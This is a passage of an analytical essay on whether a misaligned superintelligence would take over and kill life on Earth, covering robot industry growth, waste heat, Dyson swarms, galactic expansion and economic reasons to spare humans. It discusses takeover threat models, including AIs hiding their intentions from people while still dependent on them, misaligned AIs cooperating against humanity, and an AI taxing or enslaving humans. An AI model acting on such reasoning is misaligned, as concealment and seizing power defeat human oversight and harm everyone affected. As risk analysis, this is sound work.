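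On those assumptions, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from a speed-up factor of 1.2 would take 33 months, and starting from 4 would take 13, so the disagreement about today's speed-up moves the date by less than two years. If the doubling time were ten months instead of five, each of these times would double. Research also involves work other than coding, such as deciding which experiments to run. The same update mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at making such decisions on tasks with checkable answers.

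Physical work is much further behind. In their debate, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars for years, agree that factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, perhaps tens of thousands, but that the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks their main weakness is the software that controls them. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks their bodies are more of the problem. Robots can dance well, but they lack the sense of touch needed to pick something up without crushing it. They are also less durable than human bodies, which can work for decades and heal their own cuts. If a robot's elbow motor fails after a week, the robot has to go back to the factory.

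Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He suspects that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced workers. Similar gaps occur everywhere, so even if a robot did 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would still have to be there for the rest. Cotra replies that because chips are scarce, companies will pay to train AI on this kind of work, and that more capable systems will learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

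Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They differ partly because Cotra takes seriously the possibility that a superintelligence would design tiny self-copying machines, based in part on biology, and so would not need humanoid robots. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks the technology could take decades to develop.

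Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) roughly estimates how fast industry could grow once robots did all the physical work. The buildings and machines of American manufacturing are worth about twice what they produce in a year, so they could in principle reproduce themselves in about two years. Expert AI management might cut that to a year or less. Forethought also expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. If robots followed the pattern of the wider economy, the growth rate would double each time the number of robots doubled three times.

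The next table applies these figures to a population of 10,000 capable robots growing to 100 million, which takes just over 13 doublings.

| Assumed doubling time | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Six years, as in the latest doubling of the world's robots of all kinds | About 80 years |
| One year throughout | About 13 years |
| One year at first, with the growth rate doubling after every three doublings | A little under 6 years |

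The middle figure fits Lee's guess that going from a working prototype to at least 100 million affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. He and Cotra may therefore disagree more about when someone will build a good enough prototype than about how fast robots could multiply. None of these calculations accounts for shortages of materials or opposition to the factories.

### Would capability grow suddenly or gradually?

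MIRI expects AI to pass quickly from human level to far beyond it. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the strongest ones. MIRI sees no reason for AI to stay long at the level of the best scientists. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Connecting more chips can also give an AI ten times the computing power, whereas evolution could not enlarge the human brain much without making birth more dangerous.

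If AI also does the research that improves AI, a small lead could grow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a group of experts who expect the leader's advantage to grow faster and faster until nobody can catch up. Unlike MIRI, they think the leader's owners would stay in control. Another group expects slower progress, with AI replacing many workers but never overturning the existing balance of power.

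Evidence from ordinary work favours a smoother path. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) reports on an MIT study of thousands of real tasks from across the American economy, led by Matthias Mertens and Neil Thompson. They found that AI's abilities were rising steadily, without sudden surges. But people still did much of the AI research during the period studied, so the findings can't rule out a surge after AI takes over that work. Steady growth can also be fast, as METR's figures show. Even Lifland, whose scenario has a jump of about a year, now gives a median estimate of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, and a one-in-five chance that it takes more than about ten.

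The need to build factories would slow the process down, however quickly the software improved. Forethought expects robot industry to start growing later than machine intelligence, and more slowly at first, because a trained AI can run as millions of copies immediately, whereas millions of robots would take years to build even after the design was perfected. A superintelligence might therefore have to depend for some years on human workers, whom it could easily outwit. It would be vulnerable during that period if people realised what it was doing, which is why the AIs in both stories hide their intentions.

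Gradual growth would give people more chances to catch a weaker system misbehaving and learn from it. Several AIs of similar strength would also be more likely to exist at once, and an AI with strong rivals has reason to bargain with them and with people. Lifland thinks several misaligned AIs could probably cooperate against humanity, but is unsure because it would depend on how similar their goals were.

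People could also hand power to an AI a little at a time, even if it never pulled ahead of anyone. Each company and army that automates puts pressure on its competitors to do the same. Cotra describes a stage well beyond AI self-sufficiency, when humans would be worse than useless at any physical task with a measurable result and every country would rely on a fully automated military. By then, she argues, AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

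## How would machine industry kill life on Earth?

An AI that controlled the world could, in principle, leave the forests and oceans alone. The scenario's fourth premise is that unlimited expansion would destroy them, because industry on that scale uses up the land, overheats the planet and finally takes the sunlight. How soon each of these happens depends on how fast the machines multiply.

### How fast could industry double?

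Forethought estimated that an industry run by robots might double in about a year under expert AI management. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached nearly the same figure using more detailed US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment each holds. Binder calculated that an economy with robot workers could double about once a year if it put all its output into making more of itself, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years. Robots and chips make up so little of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely change the doubling time.

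Growth would start more slowly. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years, and that a shortage of precision gearboxes would currently limit production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output.

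Nobody knows how fast machines could copy themselves. Forethought looked to the doubling times of living things for a limit, but one reader of the report objected that evolution may not have found the fastest design. On that view, biology shows that very fast copying is possible but doesn't rule out machines that copy themselves faster.

### Land and pollution

A square metre of land receives about 185 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night and all weather. Solar panels that convert a fifth of it into electricity would yield about 37 watts. Panels on every square metre of land would therefore supply roughly 300 times the energy that people use today, which is a little over eight doublings. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, estimates that energy use will reach this limit in 250 to 300 years if it keeps growing by about 1.8 per cent a year. If it doubled every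 year, it would reach the limit in a little over eight years.

Deserts cover about a fifth of the land and could hold the panels for the first six doublings. Most of the damage to forests and farms would come in the next two or three doublings. People who saw the machines stay in the desert for six years might wrongly conclude that there was plenty of room.

An industry that burned coal, oil and gas would need less land, but its carbon emissions would heat the planet. According to Naudé, burning all fossil fuels would release at least 5 trillion tonnes of carbon and could warm the Earth by 4 to 10 °C. At today's rate of about 10 billion tonnes a year, that would take 500 years. If the rate doubled every year, it would take between eight and nine years. Binder expects climate damage to limit the burning of coal and gas before supplies run out. But people limit their emissions because they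 care about the damage, and an indifferent AI would care only if the damage reached its own equipment.

This pollution would kill a great many people and drive many species extinct, but Vermeer's team at RAND thought that ordinary warming would leave some places habitable. The AI could also avoid most of the pollution by using nuclear power, which needs little land and emits almost no carbon dioxide. It would then face a limit that applies whatever fuel it uses.

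### Waste heat

Nearly all energy that is used, whether by a motor or a computer, ends up as waste heat. A planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The rate at which it radiates heat rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin, a scale that starts at absolute zero.

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount, which corresponds to a temperature of 255 kelvin, or -18 °C. The ground is warmer, at about 288 kelvin, because the atmosphere traps heat. Humanity uses about 1.8 × 10^13 watts, and Earth absorbs nearly 7,000 times as much. If energy use kept doubling, waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight after a little under 13 doublings. At 2 per cent growth a year, each doubling takes 35 years, so this would take about 445 years. At one doubling a year, it would take less than 13 years.

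Earth would then have to radiate twice as much power as it does now. Its radiating temperature would rise by a factor of the fourth root of 2, about 1.19, from 255 to 303 kelvin. If the atmosphere still trapped heat as it does today, the ground would warm in the same proportion, from a worldwide average of 288 kelvin to about 342 kelvin, or 69 °C.

Most living things would die well before that. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use the same balance of incoming and outgoing energy to estimate when growth makes a planet uninhabitable:

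ΔT = T × [(1 + W/S)^(1/4) − 1]

Here T is the present surface temperature, W is the waste heat, S is the absorbed sunlight and ΔT is the warming. Three danger points come from earlier research. A rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide, because species depend on one another. At 12 °C of warming, large regions could become too hot for humans and other placental mammals. At a surface temperature of around 330 kelvin, the upper atmosphere becomes so moist that the planet can lose its water to space. The table applies the formula to each danger point, starting from humanity's present energy use.

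| Warming | Waste heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings needed | Years at 2% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 9% | 9.2 | 320 | 9 |
| 12 °C | 18% | 10.2 | 360 | 10 |
| 42 °C (ground at 330 kelvin) | 72% | 12.3 | 430 | 12 |
| 54 °C | 100% | 12.7 | 445 | 13 |

If energy use followed Binder's slower start and then doubled every year, the industry would reach the first row after about 13 years and the last after about 17. Naudé considers growth of 35 per cent a year after the invention of a superintelligence and calculates that the oceans would boil in about 26 years. His assumption that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast as the economy gives about 30 years. The difference matters little because these calculations depend far more on the growth rate than on the exact temperature at which life can no longer survive.

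The formula gives the planet's eventual temperature. The oceans would delay the warming by absorbing heat, but not for long. Once waste heat equalled the absorbed sunlight, one year of it could warm the top 100 metres of the sea by roughly 25 °C if none escaped. Balbi and Lingam's formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere, so they think the true warming would probably be greater than it predicts.

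Solar panels on the ground cause less warming than nuclear power or energy sent down from space, because most of the energy they collect would have heated the Earth anyway. They add heat only by absorbing light that the surface would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam's equations imply that even covering the whole planet, including the sea, with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 °C. An industry that relied on such panels would kill most life by shading it before the heat did. The worst overheating requires nuclear power or energy from space. Nuclear fuel would not soon run out, since the deuterium in seawater could supply 1.2 × 10^17 watts for about four million years if the machines could fuse it all.

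Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, are more hopeful about the heat limit. They find that human economic growth might continue for roughly a thousand years, because people can invent more efficient methods and replace scarce resources with others. This is a reasonable hope for a human economy, which can become richer without using more energy. It is less reassuring about a paperclip maximiser, which would use just as much energy after learning to make each paperclip with half as much, because it would make twice as many.

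Heat would become a minor problem for the machines too, but engineers can already build chips and motors that run at 69 °C. An AI might still prefer to move the industry that uses the most power into space, where it can keep adding surfaces that radiate heat. If it did so early enough, Earth would stay cool.

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year. An industry that doubles every year would be about 6 per cent smaller at any given date if it started a month late. This is a small loss for an AI with no rivals, but he thinks even a few days could matter in a war between AIs. He also considers the by-products of rapid industrial growth a much greater threat to people than the capture of the Sun's light.

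### Lost sunlight

An industry in space would get most of its power from the Sun, which gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of that. The industry could capture much of the Sun's light with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting the star. If the collectors were closer to the Sun than Earth is, they would shade Earth.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes the best-known plan for building the swarm. The plan uses Mercury as raw material and places the swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They use the power to mine rock and metal and launch them into space, where other machines turn them into mirrors and generators. These beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining.

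Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes usable power and that a tenth of this power is used to launch material. They also assume that half of Mercury's mass is suitable for collectors and that each batch takes five years to process and put in place. On these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of its mass in the last four years.

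The job takes decades mainly because of the five-year delay, since only collectors already in place can power the next round of mining. The total energy needed is small compared with the Sun's output. Lifting all of Mercury's matter out of its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes. Armstrong and Sandberg were asking what physics allows, and they assumed that machines could do every task without human help. They mention unsolved problems, such as how to cool the planet's hot core while digging it up. Their 31-year estimate is therefore better evidence that building a swarm needn't take millennia than that it would take three decades.

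A swarm might not need a whole planet. Half of Mercury's mass would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick around the Sun, but Armstrong and Sandberg expect most of the swarm to be film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A complete layer of this film would use about 0.1 per cent of Mercury, plus the struts to support it. In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong calls dismantling a planet the conservative assumption, because good enough materials would make it unnecessary.

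People on Earth would notice almost nothing for most of the construction period. The material mined in the last four years would reach its final orbits about five years later, so most of the dimming would occur between years 32 and 36. An evenly spread swarm that blocked a tenth of the Sun's light would cool Earth by about 7 °C, roughly the difference between today's climate and the last ice age. Full coverage would end photosynthesis, which nearly all food depends on.

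Plants would die without sunlight, but whether the biosphere would also freeze over, as Soares predicted, depends on what the swarm does with its waste heat. Using energy doesn't destroy it, so a finished swarm that stored none would give off as much power in heat as it took in as light. If it radiated this heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared, which plants can't use. The planet might then be dark but not frozen. If the swarm radiated its heat away from Earth or sent the energy elsewhere, the land would freeze within months, although deep water would stay liquid for centuries.

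### What would it cost to leave Earth its light?

Yudkowsky estimates that sparing Earth's sunlight would mean giving up 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, the share that Earth now receives. He describes this as leaving a hole in the swarm, but a hole covering that share of the swarm would be too small, because the Sun is much wider than Earth and its light reaches us from every part of its disc. In a spherical swarm at Mercury's distance, the hole would be about 5,000 kilometres across, and people on Earth would see only about one thirty-thousandth of the Sun's disc through it.

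To give up only as much sunlight as Yudkowsky estimates, the AI would have to capture the Sun's light and send the right amount to Earth, for instance with mirrors. Any losses along the way would increase the amount it gives up.

It could instead leave a gap wide enough for all of Earth to see the whole Sun. At Mercury's distance, the gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across, which is 1.4 × 10^-5 of the sphere's area. The gap would also have to follow Earth around the Sun. Collectors at that distance orbit in 88 days, so they would keep crossing the line between Earth and the Sun, and each would have to steer around the gap or turn edge-on while crossing it.

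In the simplest design, which needs no steering, the AI would leave a permanently empty belt 860,000 kilometres wide all the way round the Sun, in the plane of Earth's orbit. The belt's share of a sphere's surface is half the belt's width divided by the sphere's radius, or about 0.7 per cent.

| Method | Share of the Sun's output given up | The same loss as time without power each year |
|---|---|---|
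| Beam to Earth only what it now receives | 4.5 × 10^-10 | 0.014 seconds |
| Moving gap that shows the whole Sun | 1.4 × 10^-5 | 7 minutes |
| Permanently empty belt | 0.7% | 2.7 days |

Some published estimates put the belt at only about 0.004 per cent because they treat the Sun as a point. People on Earth would see only a thin strip of the Sun through a belt that narrow, and would receive less than 1 per cent of their usual sunlight.

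The least demanding method of keeping Earth sunlit takes about 16 million times fewer resources than the most demanding, so whether the burden is negligible or substantial depends on which method the AI would use. The less demanding methods also need continual attention, because Earth would gradually go dark if nobody maintained the mirrors or steered the collectors. Whether an AI would use any of these methods depends on its motives, since even the least demanding takes some resources.

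### Taking the planet apart

Earth holds about half of the rock and metal in the inner Solar System, so an AI that always wanted more material would eventually have a reason to mine all of it. Pulling Earth apart against its own gravity would take about 2.5 × 10^32 joules, a little over a week of the Sun's output. With the efficiencies that Armstrong and Sandberg assumed for Mercury, a complete Dyson swarm could supply that energy in seven or eight months. Cooling the molten interior and finding somewhere to put the material would probably take much longer.

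Dismantling the planet would be the most thorough way to end life on Earth. Bacteria several kilometres underground could survive a hot or dark surface, but not the removal of the rock around them. Dismantling is also the least relevant to human survival, because an AI able to do it would already have a vast industry, which would probably have killed everyone through heat or darkness unless the AI had taken care to prevent it.

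### Is living matter worth burning?

An AI would have only a weak motive to kill living things for their material, as Yudkowsky's line about human bodies being made of useful atoms suggests it would. All living things together contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and Earth's rocks contain roughly a hundred thousand times as much.

Soares argued that living things are worth burning for their energy. Organic matter releases about 39 million joules per kilogram of carbon, so burning the whole biosphere would yield about 2 × 10^22 joules. The Sun gives off that much in about a twentieth of a millisecond, so burning the biosphere would add almost nothing to the energy supply of an AI with a finished Dyson swarm.

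Soares answered that energy close at hand is worth more early on, because it can speed up the AI's thinking and building, and an earlier start in space would put more galaxies within its reach. The biosphere's energy is much larger relative to a young industry's needs, since it equals about 37 years of humanity's present use. An industry that began at today's level and doubled its energy use every year could run on it for nearly five years. After ten doublings, though, the same amount would last only 13 days.

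Early on, the AI would also have better fuels than living matter. The fossil carbon in Naudé's estimate is about nine times the carbon in all living things, and much of it lies in concentrated deposits. Christiano accepted that burning the biosphere would let an AI develop slightly faster, but called the gain a rounding error compared with the time it could save by not keeping Earth livable. The strongest reason to expect an expanding industry to destroy a forest is therefore that it would want the land. An AI that wanted the land for solar panels would clear the trees even if wood were worthless as fuel.

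## How far could the expansion spread, and what would it do to life elsewhere?

A machine with an unbounded goal would still seek more matter and energy after capturing all of the Sun's light, and the next large supplies are around other stars. Nobody has built a spacecraft that can travel to another star and copy itself, and astronomers have never seen a civilisation spreading through space. This part of the argument therefore rests on known physics and on models that nobody has been able to check against an actual case.

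### Sending machines to other galaxies

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that lands on an asteroid or planet and uses the material there to build factories, power stations and more probes, so the sender needs to get only one small machine to each destination. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) suggests that people may learn to build self-copying machines before they have engines fit for interstellar travel.

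Armstrong and Sandberg proposed a Dyson swarm to power launches to every galaxy within reach. They considered two sizes of self-copying machine. The heavy one, based on a design from 1980, weighs 500 tonnes and takes 500 years to copy itself. The light one weighs 30 grams, a guess based on nature, where an acorn of about a gram can build a tree that makes more acorns. Magnetic guns near the Sun would fire the probes, so they would need fuel only to slow down on arrival. The table shows how long the launches would need the swarm's entire output.

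| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram machines | Launch time, 500-tonne machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 940 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,400 years |

Even the longest of these times is short compared with the millions or billions of years the probes would spend travelling. Dust affects the results much more. At 99 per cent of light speed, a speck weighing about 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a probe can survive no more than that, so they allow 40 probes for each galaxy to make sure that one arrives.

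The number of probes needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as much dust, reaching each of the farthest galaxies would take about 700 trillion probes instead of about 31. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that travel beyond our own group of galaxies would then be problematic, and they name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design.

The probes fly straight to their target galaxies instead of hopping from star to star. On arrival, each builds a swarm of its own and sends probes to the other stars in that galaxy, so two or three generations of machines could reach nearly everything. With so few generations, copying errors have little opportunity to change the original goal.

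### The price of a month

The space between distant galaxies is expanding, and in the standard model of cosmology the expansion is speeding up. Nothing that leaves here today, even light, will ever reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance and that roughly three of them pass out of reach every year. In 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies bound to ours by gravity will still be within reach.

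| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion (about a quarter of a galaxy) |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion (about 3 galaxies) |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

If Christiano is right that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by about a month, the AI would lose one part in 60 billion of everything it could ever have. That figure is Ord's yearly one divided by twelve, and it is about 60 times smaller than the loss assumed for simplicity in the earlier comparison of goals. A completely indifferent AI that valued every galaxy equally would not accept even that loss.

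The same AI would wait to expand into space if waiting made it even slightly safer. Ord sees little reason for humanity to rush, because a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. An AI that still had human opponents could apply the same reasoning and stay hidden for decades.

By Ord's figures, thousands of stars pass out of reach every second, so a month's delay would lose an expansionist AI billions of times more than giving up the Solar System for ever. Earth's material would therefore be valuable mainly for helping it start sooner. Once it had enough industry on Mercury to launch its probes, it could spare Earth without losing any galaxies, although it would still gain a little by taking the planet.

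These limits assume that the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord warns that they may not hold if it doesn't, and a patient AI would then have much less reason to hurry.

### Two models of expanding civilisations

Olson models expanding civilisations like bubbles in water coming to the boil. They start at random places, grow in all directions at a constant speed and eventually fill the space. His model needs three main numbers: how often expanders appear, how fast their probes travel, and how long they take to visibly change a galaxy after the first probes pass. He assumes that expanders appear in proportion to the number of Earth-like planets old enough for intelligence to have evolved.

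In Olson's baseline example, probes travel at half the speed of light and visible changes take 100 million years. One expander appears per billion years in a region of about 90 million galaxies, based on Ord's figure for galaxy density. Even at that low rate, expanders would already have filled 88 per cent of the universe. Olson chose these numbers for convenience, not as the most probable ones. The example shows that fast expanders must be extremely rare if most of space is still empty.

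*Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) links one possible origin of such a civilization, an accident with a self-improving AI, to Omohundro's argument about basic drives. Olson writes that even if most alien species were monks with no interest in worldly gain, their accidents with superintelligence might be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

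*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models expanding civilizations, which it calls "grabby aliens". It assumes that they all spread at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, prevent other advanced life from arising there and last until a rival displaces them. The model isn't specifically about AI, but an expansionist AI would fit the description.

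It also has three main numbers, which Hanson and colleagues estimate from different evidence:

- **The number of hard steps.** These are unlikely stages in the evolution of advanced life. If there are six, doubling the time available multiplies the chance of completing them all by 64. Earth's history suggests a range of roughly 3 to 9.
- **The birth rate.** They assume that humanity's date is typical of the dates at which expanders arise.
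- **The speed.** Slow expanders would take up large, noticeable areas of the sky. Astronomers see none, so any expanders must be fast.

Hanson and colleagues estimate that expanding civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Humans seem to have appeared early, given that many stars will last far longer than the Sun. The model would explain this, because expanding civilisations would take the space before later ones could arise. But the model estimates the speed of expansion partly from the fact that we see no such civilisations, so that fact can't also confirm the model.

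### If machines expand, where are they?

One objection to the whole scenario is that we see no sign of such expansion elsewhere. If superintelligences often became expansionist, some should have arisen long ago on other worlds. Either we should see the galaxies they had altered, or they should already have taken ours and we would not exist.

A galaxy with a Dyson swarm around every star would be dim in visible light and bright in infrared. Ellery reports that astronomers have found no such galaxy and that several searches for swarms around individual stars have also found nothing. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. The number is 388 million for probes that left five billion years ago at 99 per cent of light speed.

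The silence also undermines a popular explanation of why we see no aliens, which is that AI destroys the civilisations that build it. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, describes Michael Garrett's version, in which AI destroys a civilisation before it has settled other planets. The explanation works only if the AI also dies out, stays at home or hides, because an AI that killed its makers and then expanded would be easier to see than they were.

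**Expanders may move too fast for anyone to see them coming.** Suppose one starts a billion light years away. Ignoring the expansion of space, its light takes a billion years to reach Earth. Probes travelling at half the speed of light take two billion, which would give people here a billion years to see it coming. At 90 per cent of light speed they would have about 110 million years, and at 99 per cent only 10 million. In one of Olson's examples, very fast expanders that are slow to alter galaxies have filled 98.8 per cent of the universe, yet are visible from only 2.5 per cent of the remaining space.

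This reply explains why we might see no sign of expanders, but only if they spread at high speed and haven't reached us. The second condition is less of a coincidence than it sounds, because anyone who evolves to ask the question must be in a place they haven't reached.

**Perhaps intelligent life is rare.** *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) reports simulations that drew each unknown quantity, such as the chance of life beginning on a suitable planet, from a wide range. In the main version, the chance that the Milky Way contains no other detectable intelligence was 36 per cent, and the chance that the universe contains none was 0.13 per cent. When De Visscher allowed life to be much less likely to begin, those figures rose to about 95 and 70 per cent. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so rarity remains a possible explanation.

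Hanson and colleagues conclude that we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if the chance of a quiet civilisation becoming an expander is below about one in 10,000. If one in ten produced an expansionist AI, we should expect to find no neighbours.

Perhaps machines expand quietly. Ivliev expects advanced AI to send out small, slow probes to observe and preserve things, and to avoid the danger of uncontrolled copying. This seems unlike a paperclip maximiser, which could use every star, but a maximiser might hide for a time to avoid alerting rivals. Ord points out that an expander could delay visible activity in each galaxy until the light from that activity could no longer give it away, and that a patient expander might lose little by waiting. Ivliev admits that even quiet expanders should have left traces near the Sun if any had arisen within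 range.

**Perhaps machines don't expand.** Ivliev also describes Sergey Popov's argument that rational AI would see no point in spreading across the galaxy, because the usual motives are prestige and romance. If that were true of every superintelligence, it would explain the silence and refute the expansion scenario, but a single exception could fill a galaxy.

### What the silence says about the first superintelligence on Earth

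The number of expanders depends on how many civilisations build a superintelligence and what fraction of those superintelligences are expansionist. We see no sign of expanders in the sky, so we can infer that the product of these two numbers is small, but we can't tell which of them is small.

Suppose someone can't decide whether a new superintelligence has a one-in-two or a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming an expander. If a million civilisations within range had each built a superintelligence, the first figure would imply 500,000 expanders and the second 1,000. We should have noticed either number, so the absence of any sign of expanders is strong evidence that there were never a million such civilisations. It doesn't help us choose between the two chances.

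The silence is evidence against expansion for someone who thinks machines might never expand. Suppose this person gives even odds to whether machines usually expand or never do, and separately gives even odds to whether civilisations are common or absent. The silence rules out common civilisations with expanding machines. The three remaining combinations are equally likely, so the probability that machines usually expand falls from 50 to 33 per cent. If the person had initially given only a 10 per cent chance that civilisations are common, it would fall to about 47 per cent.

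The silence from space is even weaker evidence about whether an AI would kill everyone on Earth. Waste heat could make the planet uninhabitable after industry doubled about ten times, which wouldn't require probes that survive a billion years in space. If travel between galaxies is impossible, any number of civilisations could have died this way without leaving a sign we could detect.

### Life in the path of the machines

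A machine from Earth could never end all sentience in the universe. Even at the speed of light, it could reach fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can see, and at half that speed the reachable volume is one-eighth as large. Other expanders would reduce its share further. In Olson's 2017 model, whoever arrives first in a galaxy keeps it, and rivals meet at a thin border. On Hanson and colleagues' estimates, an expander gets at most about 0.15 per cent of the galaxies that a machine from Earth could reach without rivals. The models don't cover whether other expanders care about anyone, so beings outside the machine's territory might be no safer.

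The machine could do to other planets within its territory what it had done to Earth. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so probes travelling at half the speed of light could cross it in 200,000 years. Life in the most distant reachable galaxies would have many billions of years before the probes arrived.

Nobody knows whether sentient life exists beyond Earth. The best explanation for why we have detected no signals from other civilisations may be that civilisations are rare, but sentient animals could still live on planets without one. Animals lived on Earth for more than 500 million years before humans built radio telescopes, and a distant planet with similar animals but no technology would send out no more signals than a lifeless planet.

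## Would an AI have any reason to spare humans?

The scenario's fifth premise is that the AI has no good enough reason to spare anyone. An AI that had taken over the world might have a use for people or care about them very slightly, and either could be enough to keep them alive. It might also have reasons to kill them other than taking their land or energy. Researchers who agree that an AI takeover is a serious danger often disagree about this premise. Their estimates of the chance that a takeover would end in extinction range from about one in four to near certainty.

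### Would the AI profit from keeping people?

Rulers have often spared much weaker subjects because the subjects' work made the rulers rich. Thompson, an economist, applies this reasoning to an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and that gives human welfare no weight. The AI needs zinc that people own, and it can buy or steal it.

Stealing zinc is cheaper for the AI than buying it, unless somebody punishes the theft. If a government can fine the AI or limit its electricity, and people would lose less by doing so than by tolerating the theft, the AI expects to be punished and pays for its zinc. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, and considers cases in which people's position gets steadily worse.

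| People's position | What they can still do | What a patient AI does |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has equally strong rivals | Move to a rival's territory | Takes a little at a time, so that they stay |
| One AI rules everywhere | Produce less | Taxes them, but leaves enough to make work worthwhile |
| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Produce only what they need themselves | Pays in advance for zinc that doesn't exist yet |

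When one AI rules everywhere, it prefers taxing people to robbing them if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, and s is what it gets in each later year, when people have little reason to work. T is what it would get every year from a tax. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much next year's zinc counts compared with this year's. Suppose that taking everything brings in 100 tonnes in the first year and 10 tonnes a year afterwards, while a tax brings in 40 tonnes every year. The AI then chooses the tax if δ is at least 60/90, or two thirds. The same formula applies when there are rivals, but s is then what remains after people leave.

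Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape from it, and the AI is short-sighted. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. It might enslave the people it spared, but a patient AI would still have reason to keep them fed, healthy and educated, because they would produce more.

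Patience gives an AI a reason to spare people only if it gets more from taxing them than it could get without them. Suppose that after robbing everyone, the AI can run the mines with its own robots and get 50 tonnes a year. Robbery then brings in 100 tonnes in the first year and 50 in every later year, which is more than the 40 tonnes a year it would get in tax, however patient it is. The formula would require δ to be at least 1.2, which is impossible. Thompson's three conditions therefore leave out a fourth, that people produce something the AI can't produce for itself with fewer resources.

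One proposed reason for an AI to spare humans is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might be better than people at mining zinc but have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as designing spacecraft. It would then leave the mining to people.

### When is the land worth more without people?

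Yudkowsky accepts the principle of comparative advantage and illustrates it with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both countries work fewer hours, even though Freedonia makes both products faster.

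The comparative advantage calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist whatever they earn. Horses could still pull carts after people invented cars, but in many cases their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. Yudkowsky also points out that European settlers did not always find it more profitable to trade with Native Americans than to take their land. A forum post, *On comparative advantage and AGI*, explains that comparative advantage shows who should do which task to produce the most, but not what anyone is paid, which can be too little to live on.

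Another post, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, adds that the standard model assumes the trading partners own themselves, so a country that dislikes the terms can refuse to trade and support itself. If a dictator conquered that country, he would still give each worker the most suitable job, but the workers' alternative to working for him would be death, and whether they benefited would depend on what he wanted.

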